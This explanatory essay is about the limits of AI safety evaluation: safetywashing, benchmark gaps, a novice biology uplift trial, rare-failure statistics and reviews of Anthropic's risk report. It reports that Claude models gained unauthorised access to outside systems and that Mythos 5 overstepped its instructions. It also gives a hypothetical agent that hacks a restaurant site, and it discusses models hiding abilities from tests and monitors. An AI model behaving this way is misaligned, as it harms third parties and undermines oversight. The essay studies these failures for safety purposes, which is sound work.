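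The table gives some of the results. A higher score always means a safer model, so a model with a lot of hazardous knowledge scores low on that measure.

| What the benchmark measures | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Resisting three kinds of attempt to bypass safeguards | −0.28 to −0.43 |
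| Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| Lacking hazardous knowledge of chemistry | −0.81 |
| Lacking hazardous knowledge of cybersecurity | −0.86 |
| Lacking hazardous knowledge of biology | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks rose with general capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, score higher on these benchmarks and announce that it had made AI safer. Ren and colleagues call this *safetywashing*.

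The results for hazardous knowledge are hardly surprising, since a model that learns more biology will usually learn more dangerous biology too. But the correlations may be weaker among today's leading models, because the sample ranged from very small models to some of the largest open ones of the time, and a range that wide strengthens almost any correlation. The benchmark also tests what a model knows, not what it can help someone do.

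Desai and colleagues' larger study from 2026 included 39 safety benchmarks. Benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked models differently, so it makes little sense to ask whether "safety" as a whole rises with ability. Ren and colleagues had found an example within a single benchmark, BBQ, which asks questions about stereotypes. When the text gave the answer, accuracy correlated with general capability at 0.77, but when the text left the answer open, the score correlated at −0.37.

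Hazardous knowledge tends to increase with general ability, but a model's tendencies are much harder to predict from that ability. Knowing how well Mythos 5 could hack would not have let anyone predict how often it would attack real people.

### Why "AGI" is a poor trigger for safeguards

A correlation across many models is also weak evidence about an unusual one. For example, a model trained only to find flaws in software might be unable to write a birthday card, but it could still help a criminal break into thousands of computers.

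Suppose a law required special safeguards for any machine that met the tests-only criterion. The narrow hacking model would be exempt, and so would a model that was better than any human at hacking and biology but couldn't remember what happened yesterday. To avoid the law, a developer would only have to find one test on which people still beat its model, such as one of the trivial tasks that Toby Walsh expects an eight-year-old to do better.

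Companies can instead set thresholds for specific dangers. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has one for automating AI research and another for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. These are better triggers because they concern the abilities that could cause the harm, though it can still be unclear whether a model has crossed one. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

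*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated. A model's failure on such a test is at least some reassurance, but once all models pass, the test can't show how far past the threshold they are.

General ability is still worth tracking for safety, because a machine that does well at almost everything may have dangerous abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Breadth is therefore a sign of possible danger and a good reason to test more widely, even before the machine beats people at everything.

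### What the usual benchmarks leave out

Researchers often discuss the danger of *loss of control*. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's definition, in which AI systems "come to operate outside of anyone's control" with no clear way to regain it.

Prandi and colleagues checked whether common benchmarks test for the abilities this might require. They collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks and compared them with the 13 capabilities and nine propensities in the EU's code of practice. They first checked a language model's labels against those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions, then used the model to label every question.

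| Capability | Questions |
|---|---|
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Reasoning about itself | 11 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 |
| Hacking | 31 |

Another 813 questions were about misalignment, but these mostly came from philosophy exams and tested knowledge of ethical theories. A model could answer all of them correctly and still behave badly.

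Prandi and colleagues studied only six sets of written questions, so Caban overstates their result in writing that the three abilities in the top rows have no coverage in "the entire public benchmark corpus". Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks, and they say that companies also use specialised private evaluations. Written questions are a poor way to find out whether a model can evade oversight. The result does show that a machine could beat people on all six benchmarks without anyone learning whether it can do so.

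*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports that researchers have since built tests in which agents could go out of control. It distinguishes between attempts in which the agent completes the task, stops safely or escapes its limits. Suppose you ask an agent to book a table at a full restaurant. It could tell you that there are no tables, or it could hack the restaurant's website and cancel someone else's booking. A test that recorded only whether the agent completed the task within the rules would count both as failures, although only the hack is dangerous.

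Only about a fifth of the evaluations in the study treat safe stopping and breaking the limits as main outcomes. Most also don't distinguish running out of time or budget from other failures. A low score can therefore hide the behaviour that a safety evaluator most needs to know about.

### From written answers to laboratory work

Models have done very well on written biology tests. In December 2025, MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* reported AISI's finding that models far surpassed PhD-level experts in some aspects of biology and chemistry. These results might suggest that models could turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker.

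In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from mid-2025, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and got no guidance from staff beyond training in safety and in using the models. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks that represent part of the work of producing a virus.

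Four people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. During the study, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The trial leaves open the possibility that AI helped. With so few successes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups' completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If AI had really doubled the rate, a trial of this size would probably have missed it.

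Some of the other results favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 per cent without it, a difference close to statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. In a later analysis of all the tasks combined, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

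The models' written scores poorly predicted how much they would help beginners, probably because laboratory work also takes practical skill and beginners may not know what to ask. The models also often gave wrong answers to questions about specific materials. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't make beginners competent, but much weaker evidence about newer models or about people who already have laboratory training.

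### A thousand clean runs

Some failures are so harmful that even a very low rate is too high. Suppose testers run a model 1,000 times in situations chosen at random from those it will meet in use, and it never does anything dangerous. By the 3/n bound, its failure rate could still be 0.3 per cent. At that rate, it would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses.

To bring the bound down to one failure per million uses, testers would need about three million clean runs.

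Anthropic had to search for rare failures of this kind in 2026, after it learned that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts, which found four such incidents and nothing else as serious. Someone who read 1,000 of these transcripts at random would have had about a 1 in 120,000 chance of finding any of the incidents.

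But a rate of once in 120 million runs is misleading, because most of those runs gave Claude little opportunity to do this. An earlier scan covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic thought the model could have had internet access, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions in about one run in five. These figures come from different models and set-ups, but they show how much a failure rate depends on the situations it covers.

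Testers can learn more from 1,000 runs if they look for situations likely to provoke a failure, as Legg's team of searchers would, but the 3/n bound then no longer applies.

### What a safety argument adds

Test scores alone don't show that a model is safe to use. Developers also need to explain why the tests would have revealed a problem, and what would prevent harm if the tests had missed one.

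Anthropic's *Risk Report* makes this kind of argument about misalignment, where a model's tendencies differ from what its developers intended. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to be severely misaligned across all their behaviour without anyone noticing. If they were, it claims, safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. It also lists ways the argument could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

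Such an argument can understate the risk if it treats related failures as independent. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a model has a harmful tendency, a 10 per cent chance that it also has a hidden ability to act on it, and a 20 per cent chance that monitoring then misses what it does. Multiplying these gives a chance of harm of 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.1 per cent. But a model that can hide an ability from testers may also be good at hiding its actions from monitors. If monitoring always misses what such a model does, the chance of harm rises fivefold to 0.5 per cent.

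Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of their safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

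A safety argument based on a model's limited capabilities has a serious weakness, because it becomes harder to make as models become more capable. It also relies on models failing at dangerous tasks, and failures are harder to interpret than successes. Developers will eventually need good evidence about what their models tend to do and how well their safeguards work. Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse.

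Outside evaluators can check such an argument only if they see enough of the evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and announces that the company has started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's.

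METR had far deeper access in a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other researchers therefore can't check whether METR chose the right one.
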